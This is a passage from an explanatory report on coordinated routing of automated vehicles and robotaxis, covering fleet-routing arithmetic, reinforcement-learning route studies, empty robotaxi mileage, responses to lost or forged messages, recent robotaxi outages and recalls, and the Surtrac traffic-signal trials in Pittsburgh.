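Prices at different intersections could also rise together without any coordination. In the Madrid design, each intersection sets its price based only on its own traffic, with no maximum. If a whole district is busy and has few alternative routes, all its prices can keep rising. Santos and colleagues would have the authorities set a maximum. An intersection that reached it would stop taking bookings for a while, so even drivers willing to pay more would have to wait or go another way.

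## What happens when only some vehicles take part, or one company runs many?

A toll on Route A would apply to every car that uses it. But for many years, coordinated routing will include only some cars, and many of those may belong to a few robotaxi companies. A company with enough cars can shorten its passengers' trips without a toll by keeping some of its cars out of the way of the others.

Suppose one company runs 1,000 of the 2,000 cars in the two-route example and chooses their routes to minimise the fleet's total travel time. The other 1,000 drivers are independent, and each takes the faster route. If the company sends f cars to Route A and all the independent drivers join them, A takes 20 + f/100 minutes. The fleet's total, in car-minutes, is

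f × (20 + f/100) + 25 × (1,000 − f) = 25,000 − 5f + f²/100,

which is lowest at f = 250. Route A then takes 22.5 minutes, so no independent driver wants to leave it. The fleet averages about 24.4 minutes, because 750 of its cars take the 25-minute route. Both groups do better than the 25 minutes of the user equilibrium, but the independent drivers gain four times as much as the fleet's passengers.

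Beyond 250 cars, each extra car on A would delay the fleet's other cars there by more than it would save its own passenger. The company ignores the delay to independent drivers, so A still carries 1,250 cars instead of the optimal 750. A larger fleet bears more of the delay itself and gets closer to the optimum:

| Fleet size | Fleet cars on A | Minutes on A | Fleet average | Independent drivers' average | Average of all cars |
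|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 22.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 23.4 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 20 | 23.3 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 2,000 | 750 | 17.5 | 22.2 | – | 22.2 |

In this example, a fleet of 500 or fewer has no effect, because there are enough independent drivers to fill any space it leaves on A. The company must therefore run more than a quarter of the traffic to have an effect. This is much lower than the share needed at intersections, where FCFS-Light brings large savings only when nearly every car is automated.

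The gain may not last. A passenger who left the fleet and drove herself would need 22.5 minutes instead of an average of 24.4. If enough passengers did this, the fleet would shrink to 500 cars and the gain would disappear for everyone. The company could keep its passengers by sending 500 cars to A instead of 250, so that everybody needed 25 minutes. Their trips would take 0.6 minutes longer on average, but they would have no reason to leave, so a company that competes with private cars might prefer a crowded Route A.

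### Cars that learn their routes

The company in the example knows exactly how traffic slows Route A. Nobody knows this for every road in a real city, so Rafał Kucharski's group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków lets simulated cars learn by trial and error. Each simulated day, every automated car picks a route and receives a score, such as its travel time with a minus sign. Over thousands of days, it learns to favour routes that score well. Researchers call this multi-agent reinforcement learning, because many cars learn at once and affect one another's scores.

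Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, simulated 1,200 drivers choosing between three routes in Csömör, a small town in Hungary. After 1,000 days, 377 of them, just under a third, switched to automated cars that learned with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates each route's score. The remaining human drivers kept their habits for the next 3,000 days, and then both groups adapted to each other for another 2,000.

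The experiment tested six kinds of score. The table compares average travel times in the final 100 days with those in the 100 days before the switch, so a minus sign means shorter trips.

| Behaviour | What the score rewards | Automated cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | A short trip for the car itself | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Collaborative | Half its own trip, half the automated cars' average | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
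| Social | Half its own trip, half everyone's average | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Competitive | A short trip for itself and long ones for human drivers | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic | Everyone's average only | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious | Long trips for human drivers | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The first four behaviours gave almost the same result. For the start and destination that Akman and colleagues examined closely, the automated cars crowded onto the best routes, and some human drivers ended up on the worst one.

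In the two-route example, a fleet that minimises its own total time helps everyone else. The collaborative cars in Csömör instead made human drivers slower, probably because they had no dispatcher. Each car learned separately and shared no information. Half of its score was an average over dozens of cars, which one car can hardly change. It could change its own travel time, so it probably learned to be selfish. The altruistic cars were scored entirely on an average of this kind, so each had little influence over its own score.

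### Why the lead shrinks

The group later built RouteRL, a simulation program with eleven road networks, in which automated cars drive as human drivers do and differ only in how they choose routes. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the program on three of these networks. In Manhattan, the automated cars arrived sooner than human drivers under every score tested, but their lead shrank when their share of traffic rose from 12.5% to 20%.

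The two-route example behaves the same way if human drivers choose imperfectly. Suppose that, because of habit and guesswork, only 60% of the 2,000 drivers take Route A, which then takes 22 minutes. The average over both routes is 23.2 minutes. If 250 drivers (12.5%) switch to automated cars that all take A, Route A slows to 23 minutes, and the remaining human drivers average 23.8. If 400 drivers (20%) switch, A takes 23.6 minutes and human drivers average about 24.2. The automated cars' advantage over human drivers falls from 0.8 minutes to 0.6, and their trips are now longer than the 23.2-minute average before anyone had an automated car.

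The size of the lead therefore depends on how much room the simulated human drivers leave on the better routes. In the Csömör simulation, these drivers chose partly at random and learned only from their own past trips, while the automated cars knew which routes earlier cars had taken that day. Many real drivers have a navigation app with live traffic, so the simulation probably overstates the lead automated cars would have over them.

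The other two demonstrations used 100 drivers each. In Cologne, 40 malicious cars lengthened human drivers' trips and shortened their own, while the malicious cars in Csömör made their own trips much longer in pursuing the same aim. In the German city of Ingolstadt, 20 selfish cars scored best with independent Q-learning, a simple method in which each car treats all the others as part of its environment. The same method failed on a much simpler network.

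### Ten learners and two roads

Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, put 22 drivers on a network with two roads that meet at a junction, where traffic from the short road must give way to traffic from the slightly longer one. The average trip lasts 53.1 seconds if everyone takes the short road and 65.9 seconds if everyone takes the long one. The slower pattern is also stable, because a driver who switched alone would have to give way to all the others.

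Ten of the 22 drivers then switched to automated cars, which trained for thousands of simulated days with each of seven standard algorithms. A single learning car had easily found the right road with every algorithm, but ten learning cars found it only with IPPO and MAPPO, where the average trip for all 22 drivers took 57.4 and 54.0 seconds respectively. With the other five algorithms, the cars chose about as well as they would have at random, and the average trip took between 67 and 72 seconds. Some algorithms began to fail with only four learning cars.

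The give-way sign makes learning hard. A car that tries the long road has priority, so it holds up the cars on the short one. Those cars get bad scores for a good choice and start trying the long road too. In a later test on the same network, one car on the long road delayed a car on the short road by 21 seconds. This resembles the swings that occur when many drivers react to one forecast, except that these cars react to each other's experiments.

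The longest training runs covered 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years of commuting, so nobody could train cars this way on real streets. Training them in simulation requires a good model of how people choose routes, and Psarou and colleagues argue that none exists. The model matters because people change routes too. When the simulated human drivers could switch roads, with a probability of 10%, even IPPO and MAPPO ended with average trips of 70 and 72 seconds.

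The experiment is stronger evidence against these algorithms than against fleets. There are only 1,024 ways to assign ten cars to two roads, so a dispatcher with a simulator could try them all. A car that took the shortest road would also have chosen correctly.

### A score that counts other drivers

The group's remedy is to lower a car's score when it delays other people:

score = −(own travel time) − β × (delay caused to others)

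The program measures the delay by rerunning the simulated day without the car and comparing everyone else's travel times. The weight β sets how much the delay counts. At β = 0 the score includes only the car's own travel time. At β = 1 it also includes the full delay to others, which gives the car's whole effect on total travel time, so the score works like the toll on Route A, but in points instead of money.

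Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, first tried this on the network with the give-way sign, again with 10 automated cars among 22 drivers. They capped the delay counted for any other driver at one point and set β to 200, so delaying one person by a few seconds counted against a car more than its own travel time. With selfish scores, trips averaged 62 to 66 seconds for automated cars and 64 to 70 for human drivers, depending on the algorithm. With the new score, they averaged 58 to 59 seconds for automated cars and 51 to 52 for human drivers.

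But on this network the best road for each car is also the best for everybody, so the new score helped the cars find a road that already suited them. That is much easier than getting them to take a worse road for the benefit of others.

The same paper includes a harder test on the road network of Saint-Arnoult. The network comes from the Urban Routing Benchmark (URB), a collection of test cases for learning algorithms that the group published in 2025. Ten of 111 drivers switched to automated cars, which trained for only 300 days with UCB, an algorithm that favours routes that have scored well or that the car has rarely tried. Compared with selfish cars, the ten cars' combined travel time fell from 1,855 to 1,848 seconds, and a single car accounted for nearly all of the difference. The total for all 111 drivers fell by 5 seconds out of 27,494, which is less than the variation between repeated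 runs. A large effect was unlikely because the ten cars were only 9% of the traffic.

Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) tested larger fleets in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*. They simulated 1,035 drivers in Ingolstadt, 40% of whom switched to automated cars after 300 days. The cars trained for 10,000 days with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes a route more likely after a good score. The human drivers kept their old habits throughout. The table shows how average travel times changed compared with the days when everyone drove.

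| Score | Automated cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (β = 0) | −3.74% | +1.66% | −0.50% |
| β = 0.1 for all automated cars | −3.79% | +1.06% | −0.88% |
| β = 0.1 for the 40% with most influence | −3.78% | +1.25% | −0.76% |

Counting the delay to others reduced the human drivers' loss by more than a third. The automated cars' gain grew by only 0.05 percentage points, while the spread between the three runs was about 0.7 points. Psarou and colleagues report, however, that the change was in the same direction in both cities they tested and at every share of automated cars.

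The two-route example shows why considerate cars can do better than selfish ones. With 1,000 automated cars that each follow this score, cars keep joining Route A until

10 + (1 + β) × x/100 = 25, which gives x = 1,500 ÷ (1 + β).

| β | Automated cars on A | Minutes on A | Automated cars' average | Average of all cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 364 | 23.6 | 24.5 | 24.1 |
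| 0.2 | 250 | 22.5 | 24.4 | 23.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 25 | 22.5 |

A weight of 0.2 produces the same split as the company that minimises its fleet's total time. Above 0.2, the automated cars lose more than they gain, and at 0.5 the independent drivers receive the whole gain.

Ingolstadt followed the same pattern at first. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 helped human drivers by another 0.1 points but left the automated cars 1.3 points worse off. Unlike in the example, it also slowed traffic as a whole by 0.5 points. In Provins, a French town where the study simulated 523 drivers, total travel time increased at β = 1.

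This is odd, because at β = 1 a car can improve its score only by choosing a route that lowers everyone's total time. The problem is probably in how the cars learn. A car's effect on a thousand other drivers varies a lot from day to day and depends on what 413 other learners are trying. Giving that effect more weight may let this noise drown out what the car can learn from its own trip.

The method also takes a lot of computing, because training 414 cars for 10,000 days requires 4.14 million extra simulations, one per car per day. Psarou and colleagues therefore tried the new score on only the 40% of automated cars whose route choices affected total travel time most. Including the runs needed to identify those cars, this took about 2.5 million simulations and kept roughly two thirds of the benefit to human drivers.

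But the considerate cars did worse than the selfish ones. With the new score in 40% of the automated cars, those cars' trips became 3.3% shorter and the selfish cars' trips 4.1% shorter. With the score in only the most influential 10%, the considerate cars' trips became 0.2% longer, while the selfish cars' trips became 4.2% shorter. A private owner would have good reason to switch the feature off. A company that owned all the cars might leave it on, because its fleet's average barely changed.

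### Who in the fleet waits?

An average travel time can hide large differences between a company's own passengers. In the two-route example, 250 passengers arrive in 22.5 minutes and 750 in 25, probably for the same fare. In *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such differences on the road networks of Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco. They took trips from the cities' taxi records and simulated one car for every junction, or 4,594 cars in Manhattan and 18,702 in Chicago. All the simulated cars belonged to the fleet.

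The researchers measured each trip's slowdown, which is its travel time divided by the time it would take on empty roads. Under GLC, the existing method with the lowest average slowdown, trips took 3.5 times as long as on empty roads in Manhattan, 4.6 times in San Francisco and 17 times in Chicago. These slowdowns are higher than any company would accept in a real service because the simulation sent out every car at the same moment as a stress test.

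In Manhattan, GLC delayed longer trips more than the shortest ones, relative to their length, while in Chicago it delayed the shortest trips most. Long trips pass more bottlenecks, but the same wait adds proportionally more to a short trip. A three-minute wait doubles a three-minute trip and adds a tenth to a half-hour one.

Hu and colleagues then compared areas of each city after allowing for trip length. Some areas did consistently worse than others, and the gaps grew with traffic. The gaps were larger between trip origins than between destinations. The stress test may partly explain this, since cars that all leave a busy district at once immediately get in each other's way. Origins and destinations might differ less if departures were spread over an hour.

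Letting the most delayed cars go first at each bottleneck made things worse in Manhattan. The average slowdown was 4.6, compared with 3.5 under GLC, and the gaps between areas grew. The rule changes the order in which cars get through the bottleneck but still sends them all there.

Hu and colleagues' own method, SPARE, changes the routes instead. At regular intervals it reroutes a limited number of the most delayed cars. It counts each road as one step plus the recent waiting at the junction at its end, and it halves the old waiting figures at each review so that past jams count for less. In Manhattan this cut the average slowdown from 3.5 to 2.8. Under GLC, trips from the worst-served area had 2.4 times the slowdown of trips from the best-served one, and SPARE reduced this ratio to 2.0.

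The gains were much smaller in Chicago, where the average slowdown fell from 17.3 to 17.1, and in San Francisco, where it fell from 4.6 to 4.5. Hu and colleagues suggest that Manhattan gained more because its jams are concentrated in a few places with usable ways around them. Picking delayed cars at random worked almost as well in Manhattan as helping the most delayed cars first, but did clearly worse in Chicago.

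### Robotaxis on city streets

All these results come from simulations in which every car is carrying someone, but real robotaxis also drive empty. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim used the monthly totals that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has to report to California's regulator. Between August 2023 and December 2025, its cars completed 13.8 million trips and drove 86 million miles in the state, with a passenger on board for 53.6% of those miles.

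So carrying a passenger one mile took nearly 1.9 miles of driving. A customer who would otherwise have driven her own car added almost 90% to the mileage of her trip. One who would otherwise have used Uber or Lyft added less, because their cars also drive empty for more than 40% of their mileage, according to earlier research. For one who would have walked or taken a bus, all of the driving was additional. The reports don't show how many customers were of each kind.

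The share of miles driven with a passenger rose from 36% in the first month to between 55% and 57% by mid-2025, then levelled off. Empty driving per trip fell from about 5.1 miles to 2.8, but total empty mileage kept rising because the number of trips grew by an average of 15% a month, doubling every five months.

Part of the cause, Abdelhalim told Smith (2026) in the Streetsblog news article *Why, Robot*, is that robotaxis set out from depots and have to spread across the city. Uber and Lyft drivers are already spread out because they start from their own homes. The share of Waymo's mileage spent driving to pick-ups has slowly fallen, probably because a larger fleet usually has a car nearby. The miles driven while waiting for a request show no such trend.

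These data don't measure congestion, because they don't show where or when the empty miles occurred, and an empty car on a quiet road at night delays nobody. Waymo's 86 million miles over 29 months are also a tiny fraction of the roughly 300 billion miles that Californians drive each year, though its cars are concentrated in a few cities. In the two-route example, a fleet's route choices help no one until it makes up a quarter of all traffic, and Waymo is far from that share.

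Researchers at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, are studying how cities could accommodate larger robotaxi fleets. Engineers Online's *Robotaxi vraagt om nieuwe inrichting van de stad* (2026), a Dutch article on this work, reports that robotaxis could make cities and outlying areas easier to reach but threaten to add traffic unless cities manage them. Kenan Zhang, an EPFL professor, is more hopeful. She says in the university's *When self-driving cars become socially intelligent* that autonomous taxis will reduce private driving and could cut urban traffic.

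Both could be right, because a robotaxi can replace several parked cars and still drive more miles than they did. Waymo's cars would have to carry nearly two separate parties at a time to bring their driving down to one mile for each mile a customer travels. They averaged 1.4 passengers per trip, which Abdelhalim takes as a sign that few people share rides with strangers.

Cities could also influence where the cars wait. A robotaxi takes up kerb space if it parks between trips and adds traffic if it keeps moving. At the end of 2025, Waymo cars averaged about 18 minutes between passengers. In *Exploring influential factors of fleet and parking management*, Lin, Zhang and Kondor (2026) simulate the management of a shared fleet and its parking together.

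## What happens when messages are lost, forged or arrive all at once?

Robotaxis stay in contact with their operator by radio, and every scheme for booking roads or junctions needs a radio link too. Links fail, some messages are forged, and a power cut can make a whole fleet request help within minutes. The harm depends largely on what a car does when it gets no answer.

### A lost Confirm

In Dresner and Stone's intersection design, a lost message causes only delay, because each side assumes the worst about the messages it sends. A car assumes its Request didn't arrive and stays out of the intersection, while the intersection manager assumes its Confirm did arrive and keeps the tiles reserved.

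Suppose the Confirm for car A goes missing in the earlier four-tile example. Car A slows down and sends another request. The manager still holds the south-east tile for A until 10.4 seconds, so it refuses car B's request even though A won't be there. Both cars are delayed, but neither is in danger. If the manager instead freed the tiles whenever it couldn't tell whether a Confirm had arrived, it might give A's tiles to B when A had received its Confirm and was on its way.

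For the same reason, Dresner and Stone's *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* (2008) rules out withdrawing a slot once the manager has granted it.

If every message is lost, no car without a slot enters and the junction closes. This keeps the cars safe but backs up traffic. At 2.5 cars per second, the heaviest traffic in the main 2008 tests, one minute without messages would leave 150 cars waiting.

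### A car that stops in the middle

A burst tyre is more dangerous than a lost message, because a booked intersection sends cars past each other with very small gaps. The other cars won't brake on their own, because they normally ignore vehicles they detect inside the intersection, where a planned near miss looks just like a coming collision.

Dresner and Stone assume that a crashed car automatically signals the manager, using a device like the one that triggers an airbag. Relying on cameras or a missing Done message would probably be slower, and cars don't have to send Done messages. Once it receives the signal, the manager rejects all new requests, broadcasts the Emergency-Stop message repeatedly and sends nothing else. It also turns any lights for human drivers red.

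Cars that can still stop before the junction do so, even if they hold a slot. Cars already inside start reacting to nearby vehicles again. Dresner and Stone first considered making them all brake at once, but that would turn cars that would have cleared the junction into more obstacles. In the final version, a car inside brakes only if it detects a collision coming.

To test this, they made one simulated car stop abruptly at a random place in the intersection and ran the simulation for another 60 seconds. Any car that touched a crashed car crashed too. Traffic was near the intersection's capacity, at 5 cars per second with three lanes in each direction and 10 per second with six. The table shows the average number of crashed cars, including the first.

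| Response | 3 lanes, all automated | 6 lanes, all automated | 6 lanes, 5% human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 | 49.3 |
| Manager rejects new requests | 2.63 | 3.23 | 2.35 |
| Broadcast also reaches 60% of cars | 1.89 | 2.69 | 1.98 |
| Broadcast also reaches all cars | 1.36 | 1.77 | 1.50 |

Most of the improvement comes from rejecting new requests, which needs no new message. The broadcast helps cars that already hold slots and would otherwise drive into the wreck during the first few seconds. It also makes the crashes milder. Dresner and Stone added up the squares of the speeds at impact as a rough measure of damage. Rejecting requests cut the total by a factor of more than 25, and the broadcast halved the remainder.

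With no response, fewer cars crashed when some drivers were human. Dresner and Stone say this is because human drivers need wider margins and don't drive blindly into a pile of cars. Traffic in those runs was also only a third as heavy, which probably explains part of the difference.

The manager learned of the crash instantly in these runs. When Dresner and Stone delayed the news by up to five seconds, each second of delay did about as much harm as 20% of the cars missing the broadcast.

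They argue that the system would still be safer than today's roads. If a crash today involves only one car, a deliberately low figure, then crashes of 3.23 cars would involve no more cars overall as long as they happened 70% less often. A 2002 US report blamed driver error for more than 95% of crashes. If those crashes were eliminated and the remaining 5% involved 3.23 cars each, about 16% as many cars would crash as today.

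The weak point is the assumption that the software itself makes no driving errors. The experiment also disabled only one car at a time, but black ice or a faulty software update could disable several at once.

### Cars that don't exist

A forged message can mislead everyone who relies on it. In the two-route example, suppose somebody adds 300 non-existent cars to the declared intentions for Route A. Drivers stop choosing A when its forecast reaches 25 minutes, which now happens with only 1,200 real cars on it. Those cars take 22 minutes, and everyone else still takes 25. The forecast is three minutes too high, but the average trip gets shorter because too many drivers were using A before.

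The opposite lie does more damage. If false reports make Route A look empty, all 2,000 drivers take it and need 30 minutes.

With binding bookings, the non-existent cars take up places on the road. If they get 300 of the 750 places on Route A, only 450 real cars can use it, and total travel time rises by 900 car-minutes. If they get all 750, Route A is empty and the whole saving of 5,625 car-minutes is lost. A traffic signal that responds to reported queues would also give green time to cars that aren't there. If the main road can carry 3,600 cars an hour, every ten seconds of green for an empty side street delays ten cars.

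False requests and false alarms at an intersection delay cars, but a false Confirm could send a car into tiles reserved for another, so the manager's messages need protection most. Dresner and Stone assume that every message can carry a digital signature, so that a car can recognise a corrupted message and treat it as lost. Signatures also exclude senders without a valid key, but a car with a valid key can still sign a false statement.

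Road sensors can catch some false announcements. If Route A's infrastructure agent expects 1,500 cars and counts 1,200, it can give less weight to the next day's announcements. But the count comes too late for drivers who have already chosen a route, and ordinary no-shows also lower it. It would be better to check earlier in the trip. If a car has booked Mill Road and then the bridge but doesn't pass a sensor on Mill Road, the bridge's agent can drop the bridge booking before it affects many other drivers.

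Limits on requests help too, such as one booking per vehicle or the short wait that Dresner and Stone's manager imposes after a rejection. They fail if one sender can obtain many identities. They also require the manager to recognise each car from one message to the next, which makes it easier to track people.

### Seven thousand dark signals

Genuine requests can also overload a system. In August 2026, Fortune reported that a prankster had arranged for 50 Waymos to be ordered to the same San Francisco street. The city had already experienced a much larger, unintended overload.

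On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for a confirmation check before they go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for checks at about the same time that a backlog built up, and the late answers added to the congestion.

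Requesting a check is a sensible rule for one car, since a short wait does little harm and a mistake could be serious, but a power cut makes all the cars request checks at once. Waymo hasn't published the numbers, so this example uses made-up ones to show how quickly a queue can grow. Suppose ten people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. On a normal day, five requests a minute come in and hardly any cars wait. If the lights go out and 40 a minute come in, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will get its answer 15 minutes later.

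Waiting cars can then block each other. According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, this happened with some stopped robotaxis, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is hard if remote assistance treats each car as an independent case. The order of service matters as much as its speed, as it does with first come, first served at intersections. Staff could perhaps also give one answer for all the cars at the same dark signal.

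Waymo chose to reduce the number of questions its cars send to staff, a check it had introduced early on, when its fleet was smaller. It also began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. These changes reduce the staff's workload but also remove some of the caution that the checks provided. During the power cut itself, the company paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

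Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should make a company that handled a blackout badly prove it can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage the roads and the radio network as well as the lights.

California has since given cities a way to clear an area. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes electronic requests from emergency officials that direct a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Cars already inside must leave and no others may enter, according to Sierra Daily News, and the rules also set standards for remote operations staff. Such a request would have helped fire engines in December only if the stopped cars had been able to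 move. Clearing an area also sends all the displaced cars onto the surrounding streets at the same time.

The rules don't cover every kind of surge. San Francisco's mayor complained to the state that Waymos had made the July 4, 2026 holiday traffic jams worse (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*).

### Stopped on the ring road

On the evening of March 31, 2026, a system fault stopped some 80 to 100 robotaxis on ring roads and other main routes in Wuhan. The cars were run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Chinese article *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), written a hundred days later, traces the fault to a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers. The cars responded with a "minimal risk" manoeuvre, which meant stopping where they were. Several other vehicles ran into the back of them, and one passenger was stuck on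 an elevated road for almost two hours.

Police found no injuries and gave a system failure as the preliminary cause. By early September Baidu had still not explained the failure, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), so the explanation that a connection was lost still comes from outside the company. It is consistent with one passenger's report that a staff member told him the network had failed. That passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an operator within seconds and got out safely, but the passenger on the elevated road got no useful help from either the button or the screen's telephone.

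Dresner and Stone's cars also stop when they get no message, but they stop before the junction, where other drivers expect a queue. A car that stops in moving traffic on a ring road is an obstacle. Dresner and Stone keep cars inside an intersection moving after a crash for the same reason. The right response to a missing message depends on where the car is, so the car must be able to choose it without help.

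A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require the car's own system to find a reasonable way to proceed if the connection becomes unstable or remote assistance fails. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China resumed approving robotaxis in July after stopping for several months. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, at first only in outlying districts. In one of them, users could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car.

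### Closures that the cars drove past

Waymo's trouble on freeways began with information that was visible on the road. Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The report covers 13 cases from the spring of 2026. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

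In some cases Waymo's software didn't recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard. Waymo recalled the software on all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better and to slow down where it detected a possible one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures before its cars reached them.

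The problem recurred on November 5, when three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. In Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), a department spokesman calls the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. He told KQED that they did so despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

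Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), the company also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The California bar stays in force until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem.

An infrastructure agent for each freeway section could have sent the cars a list of closed lanes. This would have been most useful in Phoenix, where the road authority had planned the closures. It would have helped less when the highway patrol held back traffic, since officers can decide to do this at short notice and would have to announce it just as quickly. Lists also go out of date when a crew starts late or moves its cones, so the cars would still need to recognise closures themselves.

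At Dresner and Stone's intersection, a car needs a Confirm message to enter, so the manager can close a lane by sending none for it. On a freeway, a car may enter unless something tells it not to, so a car that fails to notice a closure will treat the road as open. Requiring a booking for every freeway section would reverse this default, but a single broken roadside computer could then close the freeway to every car that obeyed the rule.

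## What have trials on public roads shown?

In trials on public roads, road authorities have chosen looser forms of coordination than a booking for every road. Traffic lights have sent each other forecasts, phones have suggested routes to drivers, and overhead signs have lowered speed limits ahead of jams. Traffic keeps moving if one of these messages is lost. The trials took place among ordinary drivers, so they are more realistic than simulations, but their effects are harder to measure because traffic changes from week to week even without a trial.

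### Traffic lights that warn each other

Surtrac, a system from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, puts a computer in the cabinet beside each set of traffic lights. *SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) describes how it works. Cameras detect approaching cars, and the computer groups them into clusters, such as a queue or a platoon. It then looks for the order of letting clusters through that gives the lowest total delay, without splitting a cluster or letting one overtake another on the same approach. Planning with clusters instead of individual cars leaves few enough possible orders for the computer to look two minutes ahead and revise its plan as often as once a second.

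Cameras alone can't detect traffic two minutes before it arrives. The intersections in the first trial were 382 feet (116 metres) apart on average, which a car travelling at 30 mph covers in about nine seconds. The computer at each intersection therefore sends neighbouring computers a forecast of how much traffic its current plan will release towards them, and when. They include this in their own plans and send the results on, so information about a platoon can travel several intersections ahead of it.

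Suppose one car is waiting on a side street and the cameras show that the main road will be empty for the next 9 seconds. A light that relied only on its cameras would give the side street a green. If changing the lights takes 5 seconds each way and the shortest green is 7 seconds, the main road would get its green back after 17 seconds. But data from the neighbouring intersection show that 20 cars will arrive in 10 seconds. Each would have to wait 7 seconds, for a total of 145 car-seconds including the side-street car's 5-second wait. If the 20 cars go first and take 40 seconds to pass, only the side-street car waits, for 55 seconds, so the computer would keep the main road green.

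These messages are forecasts, not bookings. Each computer bases its plan on its neighbours' plans, but those can change a second later. Small revisions can make neighbouring plans swing back and forth. Smith and colleagues call this "nervousness" and added a rule to dampen it. Another rule changes the lights early when a short street is about to fill up and block the intersection behind it.

If the link to a neighbour fails for less than about 20 seconds, the computer keeps using recent data. If the failure lasts longer, it estimates arrivals from the flow at its own stop line. The ordinary signal controller still enforces the safety rules, so a wrong forecast wastes time but doesn't give conflicting directions a green light at once.

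### What Surtrac achieved

The pilot covered nine intersections in East Liberty, a Pittsburgh neighbourhood where redevelopment had changed the traffic. Smith and colleagues drove each of the 12 busiest routes through it three times in each of four periods of the day, recording their position with a phone. They did this under the old signals in March 2012 and under Surtrac in June, when traffic was about 5% heavier.

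| Period | Travel time | Number of stops | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning rush | −30% | −29% | −48% |
| Midday | −33% | −53% | −50% |
| Afternoon rush | −23% | −9% | −36% |
| Evening | −18% | −35% | −28% |
| Whole day | −26% | −31% | −41% |

The old signals were a fairer baseline than the fixed-cycle lights in many simulations, because eight of the nine intersections had rush-hour timings that engineers had optimised and installed only a year earlier. Outside rush hours, those eight reacted to waiting cars without coordinating, and the ninth ran on its own fixed timing all day. Travel times improved most at midday, so some of the improvement may have come from having any coordination at all.

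Some drivers lost time. In each rush hour and in the evening, four of the 12 routes did worse on at least some measures. Three of the four that did worse in the morning followed Penn Circle, a ring road that the old timings had probably favoured.

The developers then equipped nine more intersections. *Real-Time Traffic Control for Urban Environments* (Barlow, Smith and colleagues, 2014) reports similar gains there. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019), the network grew to 50 intersections, and Pittsburgh had money to equip another 150. The developers ran both evaluations themselves, and a dozen drives under each system is a small sample, but a cut of a quarter in travel time is probably too large to be entirely due to chance.

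*Coping with Large Traffic Volumes in Schedule-Driven Traffic Signal Control* (2019) describes a later test that compared the existing version of the method with a new one at 23 Pittsburgh intersections. Each version ran for three afternoon rush hours, in consecutive weeks of July 2016. Average queues were 15% shorter with the new version. Three days per version is a small sample for judging a difference of that size, and the figures come from the intersections' own sensors.

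### Asking a light for priority

Surtrac detects cars with cameras, so the cars send it nothing. SAE International has standardised a pair of messages for vehicles' requests to traffic signals. A bus or an ambulance sends a Signal Request Message with its approach and expected arrival time, and the intersection replies with a Signal Status Message indicating whether the vehicle will get priority.

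The exchange resembles Request and Confirm in Dresner and Stone's design, but a lost reply matters much less. The light shows the decision to everyone, so a bus that receives no answer can obey it.

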